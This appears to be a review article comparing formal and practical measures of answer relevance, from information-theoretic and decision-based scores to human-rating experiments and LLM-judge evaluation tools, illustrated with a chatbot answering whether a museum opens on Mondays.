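The visitor presumably asked about Mondays in order to decide whether to go. Van Rooij's decision-based measure values a reply by how much the listener gains from being able to change their mind after hearing it. Let *EU* be expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and let *act** be the best choice before the reply. The value of the reply is

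$$V(a) = \max_{\text{act}} EU(\text{act} \mid a) - EU(\text{act}^{*} \mid a)$$

Both terms use the posterior probabilities. If the listener would choose the same action with or without the reply, the terms are equal and the reply's value is zero.

Suppose a visitor values a trip to an open museum at 10 points, a wasted trip at −5, and staying at home at 0. At even odds, going is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, so the visitor plans to go. Reply C raises the probability of "closed" to 0.9, which lowers the value of going to −3.5. The visitor now stays at home, which is 3.5 points better than going, so C is worth 3.5.

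Suppose the chatbot instead says, "There is usually a queue outside on Monday mornings", and the probability of "open" rises to 0.9. The visitor's beliefs change by 0.53 bits, the same amount as before. But the visitor would go with or without this reply, so it is worth 0.

The measure also gives 0 to "Yes, it is open on Mondays", a complete answer to the question. That seems harder to defend than ignoring the queue. Van Rooij addresses this with a second version, which compares the best expected utility before and after the reply. The reply about the queue now scores 6, because it raises the trip's expected utility from 2.5 to 8.5. He prefers this version because it rewards information that strengthens a choice as well as information that changes it.

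In the museum case, though, this version penalizes useful replies. The visitor expected a value of 2.5 before the reply, but replies A and C both lead the visitor to stay home, with an expected value of 0. Each therefore scores −2.5, although it has saved the visitor a trip that would probably have been wasted. A developer who trained a chatbot on this version would be rewarding it for giving good news.

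The information measures are special cases of these decision values, for someone whose only aim is to hold accurate probabilities. Van Rooij draws on a result by the statistician José Bernardo about a weather forecaster whose only act is to announce probabilities. Suppose the forecaster's payment must make honesty the best strategy and depend only on the probability announced for the weather that occurs. With more than two kinds of weather, the payment then has to rise with the logarithm of that probability. Under such payments, van Rooij's first measure becomes KL divergence and his second becomes entropy reduction. The second measure and entropy reduction can both be negative for the same reason, since the second measure compares the listener's prospects before and after the reply, and a reply can make them worse.

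Franke and de Jager object that decision-based measures of this kind miss the effect of statements about what is possible. "There might be a strike on Monday" can matter to a visitor who had never thought of strikes. The visitor had no existing probability of a strike for the remark to raise, so the remark has to add that possibility to the decision problem before anyone can calculate its value.

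### Mixing the two

Beliefs and acts each leave something out, and Franke, in *What's a good question?*, the abstract of a conference talk, proposes to measure an answer's relevance by a mixture of the two. The abstract gives no formula. The simplest version would be a weighted sum:

$$M(a) = (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(a) + w\,V(a)$$

If *w* is one half and one point of utility counts as one bit, "Yes, it is open on Mondays" scores 0.5 instead of 0, the remark about the queue scores 0.27, and C scores 2.02. Ranking C above the remark about the queue seems right for someone planning a trip. But the theory does not determine the weight or the exchange rate between points and bits, and changing either can change the ranking of other replies.

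The rational speech act framework includes related models, in which a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) compares speakers who try to make the listener's beliefs accurate, speakers who try to get the listener to take a particular action, and speakers who combine both aims. A speaker concerned only with the action might tell a friend crossing a road, "Cross after that car passes!" A speaker with both aims tries to give the friend beliefs that will lead to good choices in general.

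Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, combine a KL term with expected utility in a model of someone answering a question. Their main example is a café that has run out of iced tea. "No" completely answers "Do you have iced tea?", so the KL term, which measures change in belief about iced tea, gives no credit for anything more. "No, but we have iced coffee" still helps the customer to order, and the expected utility term can give it credit for that. In the data that the model had to match, 52% of freely typed replies offered the best substitute, 20% offered none, and 10% listed everything available. None offered only the unrelated option, such as Chardonnay in the café example.

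The model estimates the customer's goal from the question. For each of several possible goals, it calculates how likely a person with that goal would be to ask the question, then uses Bayes' theorem to estimate which goal the customer has. This partly solves a problem that also arises in the museum example, where a grader has to infer why the visitor is asking about Mondays before it can distinguish helpful extra information from padding.

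### Padding leaves the score unchanged

Split Reply B into *a*, the statement that the museum is closed on Mondays, and *r*, the three facts about the building. Suppose that *r* is independent of the question given *a*. This means that once the visitor has heard *a*, the building is just as likely to have these features whether the museum is open or closed:

$$P(r \mid q, a) = P(r \mid a) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ with } P(q \mid a) > 0$$

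Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each answer after the whole reply:

$$P(q \mid a, r) = P(q \mid a)\,\frac{P(r \mid q, a)}{P(r \mid a)} = P(q \mid a)$$

The fraction equals 1, so A and B give the same posterior, and their priors are also the same. Entropy reduction, KL divergence and its symmetrised form depend only on the prior and the posterior, so each gives A and B the same score. Van Rooij's values do too, provided that the payoffs depend only on which answer to the question is true. Otherwise the scores could differ, because a visitor who would cross town to see a sandstone front gains something from B that is unrelated to Mondays.

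Suppose A leaves the visitor 95% sure that the museum is closed, and 30% of museums have sandstone fronts, whether they are open or closed. After the visitor hears about the front, the probability of "closed" is 0.95 × 0.3 divided by (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.3), which is still 0.95. If the visitor believes A completely, the assumption about sandstone isn't needed, because the probability of "closed" is already 1 and no compatible fact can raise it.

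Padding therefore doesn't change the score. This is better than a metric that rises with length, but it loses the tiebreaker in Groenendijk and Stokhof's ordering, which put A above B because A claims less. The same proof works for evasions. If Reply D leaves the visitor at even odds, D followed by the history of Lyon does too, and scores 0.

The words "given *a*" are essential. A visitor who doesn't know the library's hours learns nothing about Mondays from "The museum keeps the same hours as the library", and a visitor who sees no connection between the two buildings learns nothing about the museum from "The library is closed on Mondays". Together, the two sentences answer the question. A grader that scored each sentence separately and deleted those that scored 0 would delete the whole answer.

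Independence can also fail because of how people respond to detail. A chatbot that gives the number of steps on the staircase may seem to know the building well, and the visitor might then be 97% sure of "closed" instead of 95%. If the visitor started from even odds, KL divergence would rise from 0.71 to 0.81 bits and the symmetrised version from 1.91 to 2.36. Hartzell's approach has to count this as an increase in relevance, because it doesn't take into account whether the visitor had a good reason to become more confident. Rewarding a model for moving its readers' beliefs would therefore encourage it to sound well informed.

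### Charging for length

To rank A above B, the score has to include a cost. In rational speech act models, a speaker's basic reward for an utterance is the logarithm of the probability that a listener assigns to the intended meaning, as in *Indefinite Pronouns Optimize the Simplicity/Informativeness Trade‐Off*. Many models then subtract a cost, which can stand for the length of the utterance or the trouble of producing it. A score for replies could do the same:

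$$\mathrm{Score}(a) = \mathrm{KL}(a) - c \times \text{number of words}$$

The table applies this to the museum replies for a visitor who starts at even odds and believes the chatbot completely, assuming that D, E and F don't change the visitor's beliefs.

| Reply | Words | KL divergence (bits) | Score at 0.01 bits a word | Score at 0.04 bits a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
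| B (closed, plus three facts) | 21 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| C (staff off) | 5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| D (hours vary) | 8 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| E (I don't know) | 3 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| F (Lyon's rivers) | 8 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.32 |

With the lower penalty per word, the order is close to what most people would want. A scores above B, every helpful reply scores above every unhelpful one, and the honest "I don't know" scores above the evasion. With the higher penalty, B, the padded answer, falls below C, the hint. B and C switch places at about 0.03 bits a word, and the theory gives no basis for choosing a penalty above or below that value. Tsvilodub and colleagues include a cost term in the general design of their model but set it to zero in their simulations.

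As in Groenendijk and Stokhof's ordering, a useful addition still raises the score if the grader takes the question to be about the whole week. If the visitor gives each day an independent 50% chance of being open, adding "but it is open on Tuesdays" adds 1 bit to the score, and the lower penalty subtracts only 0.06.

Word count is also a poor measure of the effort of understanding a reply, which Sperber and Wilson's theory counts against the reply's relevance. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, discuss a woman who turns down coffee by saying that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Her listener has to supply the premise that coffee is an energizing drink. Reply C likewise leaves the visitor to work out what the staff's day off means for the museum, but a per-word penalty lowers its score less than A's. An empty reply would have no penalty and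 would score 0, ahead of "I don't know", so a developer using this formula would need a separate rule for silence.

### Who supplies the probabilities?

All of these measures need numbers that a transcript doesn't contain. Warstadt and Agha collected them by having three people per judgement mark on a slider how likely an answer was before and after each reply. This is manageable for 150 short dialogues but impractical for a chatbot with thousands of users a day. If people have to judge each reply anyway, it would be simpler to ask them whether it was relevant.

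The scores also differ between listeners. Under KL divergence, Reply A scores 1 bit for a visitor at even odds, 0.32 bits for one who is 80% sure that the museum is closed, and 0.01 bits for one who is 99% sure. A developer could avoid choosing a listener by giving all *n* possible answers the same prior probability. KL divergence and entropy reduction would then agree, and a complete answer would always earn the maximum, log₂ *n* bits. Dividing by that maximum would put every score between 0 and 1. But the score would no longer reflect what real visitors already know. The developer would also still need a posterior, which for Reply C depends on what people believe about museums and volunteers.

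Decision values also require utilities. In the café study, the original model used people's slider ratings of how well each drink would satisfy someone who wanted a different one. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the same options from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini was good at turning goals into ratings but had trouble judging whether a reply was true in a given situation. It is a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and they may not have this weakness.

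Open questions are harder because a grader also has to decide what the possible answers are. "Is the museum open on Mondays?" has two possible answers, but "Why does the museum close on Mondays?" has no obvious list, so the entropy depends on how finely the grader divides the reasons. A program that has only the text must either generate the possible answers and estimate their probabilities, or instead use something it can compute directly, such as distances between embeddings.

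## Do the formal measures predict which replies people find helpful?

Warstadt and Agha tested Roberts's rule, entropy reduction and KL divergence against ordinary readers' judgements of how helpful replies were. They collected probabilities from one group of people and asked a different group to judge the same replies.

They wrote 150 short dialogues, each with a context, a yes-or-no question and a reply. There were ten questions, each with three contexts and five replies. In one set, the reader is a burglar who has been watching a house for a week, and the question is "Is there anyone inside the house?" One context makes "yes" unlikely, because the family seems to have left for vacation. In another, the family usually watches television together at this time, which makes "yes" likely. In the neutral context, the family often goes out to dinner around now. The five replies differ in how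 strongly they support "yes":

| Reply type | Reply to the burglar |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive | "The whole family is inside the house." |
| High certainty | "I heard voices coming from inside." |
| Low certainty | "There's a light on." |
| Non-answer | "The house has two entrances." |
| Reductive | "If there are cars in the driveway." |

Museum reply A, "No, it is closed on Mondays", would be an exhaustive reply if the question were "Is it closed on Mondays?" Reply C, about the staff's day off, would count as high or low certainty depending on what the visitor believes about volunteers. The remark about the sandstone front would be a non-answer on its own.

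Three people made each judgement, using a slider from 0 to 1. One group gave the priors from the context alone, another gave the posteriors after reading the reply, and a third rated how helpful the reply was. Nobody did more than one of these tasks, so the people rating helpfulness had not first put numbers on their own beliefs.

Each participant rated one dialogue for each of the ten questions, plus five filler items that tested attention and comprehension. Of 147 submissions, 105 passed at least four of the five filler items. Because people tend to avoid the ends of a slider, Warstadt and Agha stretched the scale there, so that a position of 0.9 counted as 0.964. The adjustment matters for KL divergence, which is very sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1.

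They also dropped 32 of the 150 dialogues because the highest and lowest of the three ratings for the prior, the posterior or the helpfulness differed by more than 0.75. With only three raters, one careless person could cause such a gap, so some filter was reasonable. But some of the disagreement may have been real, so the remaining 118 dialogues are easier cases than a chatbot's users would provide.

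### The type of reply mattered and the context did not

The contexts changed people's expectations as intended. The median prior for "yes" was 0.12 in the unfavourable contexts, 0.57 in the neutral ones and 0.80 in the favourable ones. But context had almost no effect on how helpful people found the replies. It explained 0.2% of the variance in helpfulness, while the type of reply explained 78%.

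KL divergence undervalues expected answers. A reply that leaves the burglar 99% sure that somebody is home scores 2.95 bits if the prior probability was 0.12 but only 0.26 bits if it was 0.80. Entropy reduction gives the higher score at the prior of 0.80, with 0.64 bits compared with 0.45 at 0.12. Neither difference affected how helpful readers found the reply.

Roberts's rule predicts people's ratings less well. If people judged relevance by whether a reply rules out an answer, their ratings should form two groups, one for exhaustive replies and one for everything else. People did treat exhaustive replies and non-answers as clear categories, but their ratings of the other types covered the whole scale. They also found high-certainty replies more helpful than low-certainty ones, although neither type rules out an answer.

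Adding a middle category for partial answers that don't settle the question doesn't fix the rule for yes-or-no questions, because every partial answer to one is also a complete answer. Adding reductive answers to the theory doesn't help either, because people on average found them less helpful than high-certainty replies, which are not reductive. Warstadt and Agha expect similar problems with open questions, which they did not test. If someone asks what is for dinner, "There are hamburger buns on the counter" seems more relevant than "Not lasagna", but only the second rules out an answer.

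The experimenters assigned the reply types themselves when they wrote the replies, according to how strongly each reply should support "yes". The figure of 78% shows that readers respond to the strength of the evidence in a reply, but it is not a rival theory, because a program scoring a new reply would still need a way to work out how strong its evidence is.

### Two crude baselines beat both theories

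Warstadt and Agha compared the graded measures by calculating each one from the average ratings and correlating it with helpfulness. They converted KL divergence to a "KL utility" between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − 10^(−KL), so 1 bit becomes 0.9 and 2 bits become 0.99. The conversion keeps the replies in the same order, so it doesn't affect a rank correlation. They also included two baselines that nobody had proposed as theories of relevance.

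| Measure | Rank correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Posterior probability of "yes" | 0.57 |
| Distance between prior and posterior | 0.54 |
| KL utility | 0.37 |
| Entropy reduction | 0.34 |

Warstadt and Agha had predicted that KL utility would clearly beat entropy reduction, but with 118 dialogues, a gap of 0.03 is too small to favour either. Their earlier talk abstract, *Testing gradient measures of relevance in discourse*, had reported stronger preliminary results. KL divergence fitted better, and both measures captured much of the variation that Roberts's rule misses. The full paper still finds clear advantages for KL divergence in particular dialogues, but not in the overall correlations.

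The posterior on its own succeeded partly because of the replies chosen for the experiment. They all either raised the probability of "yes" or were meant to leave it unchanged, so a high posterior usually meant that the reply had provided good evidence. In the museum case, reply A lowers the probability that the museum is open to about 0, so the posterior alone would rank it as the least helpful reply possible.

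Measuring how far the posterior is from 0.5 would fix that problem, but it would still score a reply on confidence that came from the context. In one dialogue, Tony has bought a book-shaped birthday present for Ethan, who loves cooking, and the question is whether it is a cookbook. Given the context, the probability of a cookbook was already 0.75. The reply "Ethan's sister gave him fuzzy socks" only changed it to 0.72, and people gave the reply a helpfulness of 0.

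The distance between prior and posterior handles the socks dialogue correctly because the belief hardly moved. But it can't score a reply highly when people already expect the answer. In another dialogue, readers gave a 0.71 chance that a friend had won the lead role in a school musical, then learned that he was very happy to have got the part. The posterior was 0.99 and the helpfulness was 1, the maximum, but the distance was only 0.28. KL utility does better, at 0.65, because it gives extra weight to changes that end near certainty.

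Measurement error may also explain some of the posterior's lead. The posterior is a single average of three ratings, whereas the other measures combine two such averages and so include the noise in both. Measurement error explains less of the gap between the plain distance and KL utility, since both use the same two averages, although the logarithms in KL divergence magnify small errors when the prior is close to 0 or 1.

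### Where the measures go wrong

The correlations don't show how the ratings and the formal measures compare in individual dialogues. The table gives the average ratings and the entropy reduction, in bits, for six replies that Warstadt and Agha discuss.

| Reply | Prior | Posterior | Entropy reduction | KL utility | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any cake left? "There are three slices left." | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
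| Is anyone in the house? "I heard voices coming from inside." | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Did Adam get the part? "Adam was very happy to learn that he got the part." | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Is Maria from Madrid? "She's either from Madrid or Moscow." | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Is anyone in the house? "If there are two cars in the driveway, then someone is home." | 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.1 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
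| Did Tony get Ethan a cookbook? "Tony asked about cookbook recommendations the other day." | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The reply about voices in the house is evidence against entropy reduction as a predictor of helpfulness. The burglar was nearly sure that the house was empty and is now quite unsure, so the score is negative, yet people found the reply extremely helpful. KL utility gives it 0.88. Taking the absolute value of entropy reduction would make the negative score positive, but the news about Admiral's rival would still get 0.

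KL divergence also mispredicts how helpful people found the cookbook reply. Readers already suspected that Tony had bought a cookbook, and learning that he had asked for recommendations raised their estimate of the probability by only 0.09. The reply's KL utility is therefore close to zero, but people rated it as helpful as the news about the cake, which moved their belief by 0.78. They evidently value confirmation of what they already think. People found high-certainty and exhaustive replies very helpful whether the prior was low or high.

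Adjusting the scale cannot fix this. The reply about Maria shifted the average belief by 0.16 and the reply about cookbook recommendations shifted it by only 0.09, yet people found the cookbook reply more helpful. Any measure that always rises with the size of the shift will put these two replies in the wrong order. Weighting the posterior more heavily would help with this pair, because the cookbook reply leaves a belief of 0.81, which is closer to certainty than the 0.50 left by the reply about Maria. But the reply about the voices, which also leaves the burglar unsure, would then score too low.

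Van Rooij's decision-based measures, which the experiment did not include, have similar problems. One version gives credit only when a reply changes the listener's plan. It would reward the voices, which presumably make the burglar go home, but would give the cookbook reply nothing if the listener was already planning to buy Ethan something else. Another version compares the listener's prospects before and after the reply. It would reward the cookbook reply for confirming that plan, but would penalise the voices for being bad news.

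### What a probability leaves out

The conditional reply about the driveway suggests that the formal measures leave out whether a reply helps someone find the answer. The reply doesn't tell the burglar whether anyone is home, and the average belief rises only from 0.30 to 0.44, but the burglar can now find out by counting the cars. Roberts's theory accounts for this through its strategies for answering a question, where an easier question helps to settle a harder one. A measure based only on the change in belief about the house would miss it. The same problem would arise with a chatbot's reply "The Monday hours are on the museum's website", which leaves the visitor no surer about Monday but able to find the answer with one click.

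Warstadt and Agha suggest that the reply about Maria helps in a different way. At first, the reader knows only that she comes from a big European city, so 0.34 is a shaky guess. After hearing "Madrid or Moscow", the reader still can't say which, but has a much better reason for putting the chance at one half. They call this a reduction in higher-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the probability should be. Two museum visitors might both put the chance of a Monday closure at 0.5, and that number alone wouldn't show that one has no idea while the other knows the museum closes every second Monday.

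A simpler explanation for that dialogue is that readers may have judged the reply as an answer to "Where is Maria from?", because in the context the reader has forgotten where she comes from. The reply is a good partial answer to that wider question because it rules out every city but two, even though it leaves open whether she is from Madrid. The ratings can't separate the two explanations, because the experiment measured only beliefs about Madrid.

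For their follow-up, Warstadt and Agha planned to ask participants how confident they were in their probabilities, and to test further measures, including the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor of a reply is how many times likelier the reply would be if the true answer were "yes" than if it were "no". By Bayes' theorem, it is also the ratio of the posterior odds to the prior odds:

$$\mathrm{BF}(a) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid a)\,/\,P(\text{no} \mid a)}{P(\text{yes})\,/\,P(\text{no})}$$

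The Bayes factor is attractive here because the context mattered so little. A reply with a Bayes factor of 9 raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.9 and a belief of 0.8 to 0.97. The Bayes factor counts both changes as equally strong evidence, while KL divergence scores them very differently.

The published averages suggest that the Bayes factor alone won't predict which replies people find helpful. They imply a Bayes factor of about 75 for the slices of cake and 11 for the voices, but only 1.7 for the cookbook recommendations, slightly below the 1.9 for "Madrid or Moscow". The cookbook reply would therefore count as weak evidence, although people found it just as helpful as the reply about the cake. Participants may have understated how much the recommendations changed their minds, or the reply may mainly have made them more confident in an estimate that barely changed. The planned confidence ratings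 could help test the second explanation.

### Helpful is not quite the same as relevant

The experiment asked people how helpful replies were and used their answers as judgements of relevance. In these dialogues helpfulness and relevance mostly go together, but a reply can have one without the other. "The house has two entrances" doesn't address whether anyone is home, yet a burglar might find it useful. A false "Yes, from ten o'clock" addresses the visitor's question but wouldn't help. Participants had no particular reason to doubt the replies they read, so the experiment can't show how much doubt would change their ratings.

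All ten questions were yes-or-no, and none of the replies was written to support "no". Warstadt and Agha planned to add negative replies in the follow-up. These would test both the posterior baseline and entropy reduction more fairly. Entropy reduction should fail worst when a reply undermines a confidently held belief, and the dialogues contained few such cases.

A more important gap for automatic scoring is that none of the five types was a padded answer like museum reply B. The information measures give A and B the same score as long as the extra facts don't bear on the question, but the experiment didn't test whether readers would rate them equally. Readers might ignore the sandstone and the staircase, or find B less helpful because they have to read through those details. The experiment also had no type for "I don't know" or for a deliberate evasion like D, so it doesn't show whether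 people prefer an admission of ignorance to advice to plan ahead.

*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often answer yes-or-no questions with more than a plain "yes" or "no", and presents two studies of how they choose what to add. Readers are therefore used to answers that contain more than the question strictly asked for, so we shouldn't assume that they mark down every extra sentence. But what speakers choose to say is only indirect evidence of what listeners find helpful. A direct test would have people rate the same answer with a useful addition, with an irrelevant one and with none.

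## How do evaluation tools turn relevance into a number?

Evaluation tools score relevance from the text alone, without measuring what anyone believed before or after reading the reply. Most of them call the score "answer relevance" or "answer relevancy", but they calculate it in very different ways.

The simplest method embeds the question and the reply and takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis* (2026) describes a system that searches medical tele-mentoring sessions and scores its answers this way. The calculation needs only two embeddings and no large language model. However, it measures only topical similarity. For example, Reply A, "No, it is closed on Mondays", might score 0.6 and Reply D, "Opening hours vary, so visitors should plan ahead", 0.5. A reply that repeated the visitor's question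 word for word would score 1, the maximum.

### Guessing the question from the reply

Ragas avoids comparing the question with the reply directly. Its question-regeneration score rests on the idea that if a reply answers the question, a model that has only the reply should be able to guess what the question was. The calculation has three steps:

1. A language model writes *N* questions that the reply could be answering. *N* is 3 unless the developer changes it.
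2. An embedding model turns each of these questions, and the real one, into an embedding.
3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the guessed questions and the real one.

As a formula, with *E*<sub>o</sub> for the embedding of the original question and *E*<sub>g,i</sub> for that of the *i*-th guess, this is

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(E_{g,i},\, E_o)$$

A separate rule in Ragas sets the score to 0 if the model flags the reply as noncommittal on every attempt.

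In the documentation's example, the reply "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" to the question "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.92. A direct and complete answer can therefore score below 1, presumably because the guessed questions are worded slightly differently from the real one. A developer who read the score as a percentage would think that something was missing from the reply.

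This design has two strengths. It doesn't take truth into account, which is right for a measure of relevance in the narrow sense. The false reply "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays" leads to much the same guessed questions as a true one. The design can also detect when half of an answer is missing. In the France example from Ragas, the reply leaves out the capital, so the guessed questions are only about the location. They resemble the real question less than they would if the reply had also named Paris.

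The weakness is that people leave out of an answer what the question has already supplied. In the original version by Es and colleagues, the prompt is "Generate a question for the given answer", followed only by the reply. From the word "No" alone, a model cannot infer that the question was about a museum. Reply A contains slightly more information because it mentions Mondays and closing, but "it" could be a shop or a library. The table shows how this might affect the score, using guesses and similarities invented for illustration.

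| Reply | Possible guesses | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | Is it raining? Are you coming tonight? Do you smoke? | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A: "No, it is closed on Mondays." | Is the library open on Mondays? Is the shop open on Mondays? Can I come on Monday? | 0.82, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.79 |
| "No, the museum is closed on Mondays." | Is the museum open on Mondays? Can I visit the museum on a Monday? Which day does the museum close? | 1.00, 0.92, 0.84 | 0.92 |

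All three replies are complete answers under Roberts's rule, and all give the same 1 bit of information to a visitor who starts at even odds and believes the chatbot. Their scores differ only because they repeat different numbers of the question's words. If a team uses this metric to compare a terse chatbot with one that restates every question before answering, the second has an advantage unrelated to how well it answers.

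One remedy is to give the model more context. An earlier page of the Ragas documentation, *Answer Relevance*, lists the retrieved documents among the inputs. A document that named the museum could help the model work out what "it" refers to. The current documentation describes a score calculated from only the question and the reply.

### Masking shared words and removing segments

The opposite problem arises in specialised fields, where a reply can earn a high score just by using the right vocabulary. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated answers to 1,412 questions about natural hazards, such as an engineer might ask about hurricane damage to Miami's electrical grid. Almost any reply to that question will mention hurricanes, the grid and Miami, so the guessed questions will mention them too. They will therefore resemble the real question even if the reply says nothing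 useful.

Their version adds a masking step. A language model first replaces such terms in the answer with placeholders, so that "electrical grid" becomes INFRASTRUCTURE. It then generates five questions from the masked answer, and the score is their average similarity to the real question:

$$\tilde{R}(q,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}(q, \tilde{q}_i)$$

Here *q* is the real question and each *q̃*<sub>i</sub> is a question generated from the masked answer. The aim is to reward generated questions that ask the same thing as *q*, rather than those that only share its nouns.

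In the museum example, masking turns both Reply A and "No, it is closed on Tuesdays" into "No, it is closed on DAY", so the score can't tell an answer about Monday from an answer about some other day. SCORE partly makes up for this with a separate test, which changes the hazard or the location in a question and checks whether the system's answer changes as well. The formula, as written, also compares the model's guesses with the unmasked question. The model can't recover "Mondays" from even a perfect answer if masking has removed the word, so scores should fall for good and bad answers alike. For Reply A, an illustrative score might drop from 0.79 to 0.60.

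SCORE also measures how much each part of a long answer contributes. It uses a reranker, a model designed for putting search results in order, which takes a question and a text together and returns a single number for how relevant the text is. The contribution of segment *a*<sub>i</sub>, such as one bullet point or paragraph, is the amount by which the number drops when that segment is left out:

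$$\Delta_i = R(q,a) - R(q,a_{-i})$$

Suppose the reranker gives the whole of Reply B a score of 5.0. Without its first sentence, B might get 1.0, so the sentence that answers the question contributes 4.0. Without the sentence about the sandstone front, B might get 5.3, so that sentence contributes −0.3, which means it lowers the score. Reply A has only one segment, so there is nothing to compare.

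This method works when an answer depends on two sentences together, such as the pair about the museum and the library keeping the same hours. Leaving out either one leaves the question unanswered, so with a good reranker, both should show a large contribution. The method fails when sentences repeat each other. If a reply states twice that the museum is closed on Mondays, leaving out either statement barely changes the score, so both appear worthless.

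Shomee and colleagues use the contributions to put an answer's most relevant segments first. They don't delete the others or subtract anything from the relevance score, so padding would move to the end of the reply but stay in it. They report that reranking changed the order of 1,393 GPT-4o answers and 1,397 Gemini 2.5 answers, and they take this frequency as a sign that the reranker meaningfully reweights the points. That is weak evidence, because a random shuffle would change nearly the same share. An answer with five points has 120 possible orders, so shuffling would change more than 99% of such answers, and the reranker changed just under 99%.

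They also compared the relevance scores with human ratings of 50 answers, each rated by two people. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33 with GPT-4o as the evaluator and 0.32 with the much smaller open model Qwen3-8B. The two people's ratings of the same answer correlated at only 0.22, so Shomee and colleagues describe their metrics as reasonable stand-ins for people. But the raters may have agreed too little for the test to show much. With 50 answers, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.56. These figures also combine the effects of masking and ordinary question regeneration, so we can't tell from them whether masking helps.

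### Counting the relevant statements

A statement-share score splits the reply into separate statements, has an LLM judge decide which of them are relevant, and divides:

$$\mathrm{Share}(a) = \frac{\text{number of relevant statements}}{\text{total number of statements}}$$

*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed rubric for scoring relevance. The researchers built four sets of simulated workplace emails and tested how well AI systems could answer questions about them, such as a project's current status. The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the question, the system's answer and a reference answer. It lists every statement in the system's answer, marks each as "relevant" or "superfluous" with a short reason, and returns the counts and the score.

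A statement is relevant if it directly helps to answer the question, and superfluous if it isn't needed, even if it's correct. Under the rubric, the judge should allow brief framing but penalize long digressions, unrelated facts and too much background. A special rule counts an empty answer or "I don't know" as relevant. An empty answer needs such a rule because the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero.

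Reply A would score 1 because its only statement is relevant. A bare "No" would also score 1, since the judge is given the question and the reply doesn't need to repeat it. This design therefore avoids the main fault of question regeneration.

This method's own weakness is that the score depends on how the judge splits the reply into statements. Most people would count four statements in Reply B, one of them relevant, for a score of 0.25. But a judge could count "No" and "it is closed on Mondays" separately, which makes two out of five, or 0.4. Every statement also has equal weight, so a digression of the same length counts once if the judge treats it as one statement and five times if the judge splits it into five. The formula uses only the number of relevant statements and the total, so it has no term for length, despite the instruction to penalize lengthy digressions.

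The share also doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. Sutradhar and colleagues measure that separately as completeness, the fraction of the reference answer's points that the reply covers. They compared two systems that search the emails repeatedly before answering, ReAct and an adapted version of Onyx. On all four sets of emails, Onyx scored higher on relevance and lower on completeness. On the set about a data engineering team, Onyx got 0.71 for relevance and 0.45 for completeness, while ReAct got 0.59 and 0.64. ReAct apparently included more material overall, both needed and unneeded.

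In a second experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the answers, Kimi K2.6 judged them, and distracting emails were mixed in. Onyx scored 0.90 for relevance and 0.11 for completeness on the same project. Its answers covered about a ninth of what they should have, but the judge found little in them superfluous. If the system often answered "I don't know", the rule for such answers may have raised its relevance score. A developer who looked only at relevance would have thought this system better than the one that scored 0.59.

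Sutradhar and colleagues guard against this by combining five scores. Completeness and soundness, which is the absence of factual errors, each make up 30% of the total. Relevance and faithfulness each make up 15%, and readability makes up the remaining 10%. They chose the weights based on their own judgment of what matters. Correct material beyond the reference answer lowers neither completeness nor soundness, so padding could mainly lower the relevance score, which can reduce the total by at most 0.15.

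### Asking a judge for a mark

The most direct method is to describe relevance to an LLM judge and ask it for a score. LangCheck, a library of metrics for checking generated text, scores an answer 0 if it is not relevant, 0.5 if it is partially relevant and 1 if it is fully relevant. TruLens, another open-source toolkit, also prompts a judge to score answer relevance. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* recommends this method for the common case where a company has few known answers to compare with. Any such judge should give Reply A the top score.

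What the number means depends on the prompt. As a baseline for their own metric, Es and colleagues asked an early version of ChatGPT to grade answers directly from 0 to 10. These grades matched people's preferences less often than their metric did. ChatGPT sometimes gave both answers in a pair the same grade, and they had to break those ties at random. They also asked it to pick the more relevant of two answers, but the result of this method can depend on which answer comes first.

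Some scales build in a penalty for irrelevant additions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-Assisted Query Understanding for Live Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, entered a competition in which systems had two hours to answer a fresh batch of questions from a fixed collection of web pages. To test their system beforehand, they wrote a relevance prompt that followed the competition's criteria. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the reply, along with four worked examples of different marks, and returns one number:

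| Mark | Meaning | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct, with nothing irrelevant | A |
| 1 | correct, but with irrelevant information | B |
| 0 | no answer | E, "I don't know" |
| −1 | incorrect | "Yes, from ten o'clock" |

This scale ranks A above B, B above an honest admission of ignorance, and that admission above a wrong answer. Many developers would want that order. But the scale measures relevance in the narrow sense only among correct replies. "Yes, from ten o'clock" addresses the visitor's question as directly as A does, but it gets the lowest mark because it is wrong.

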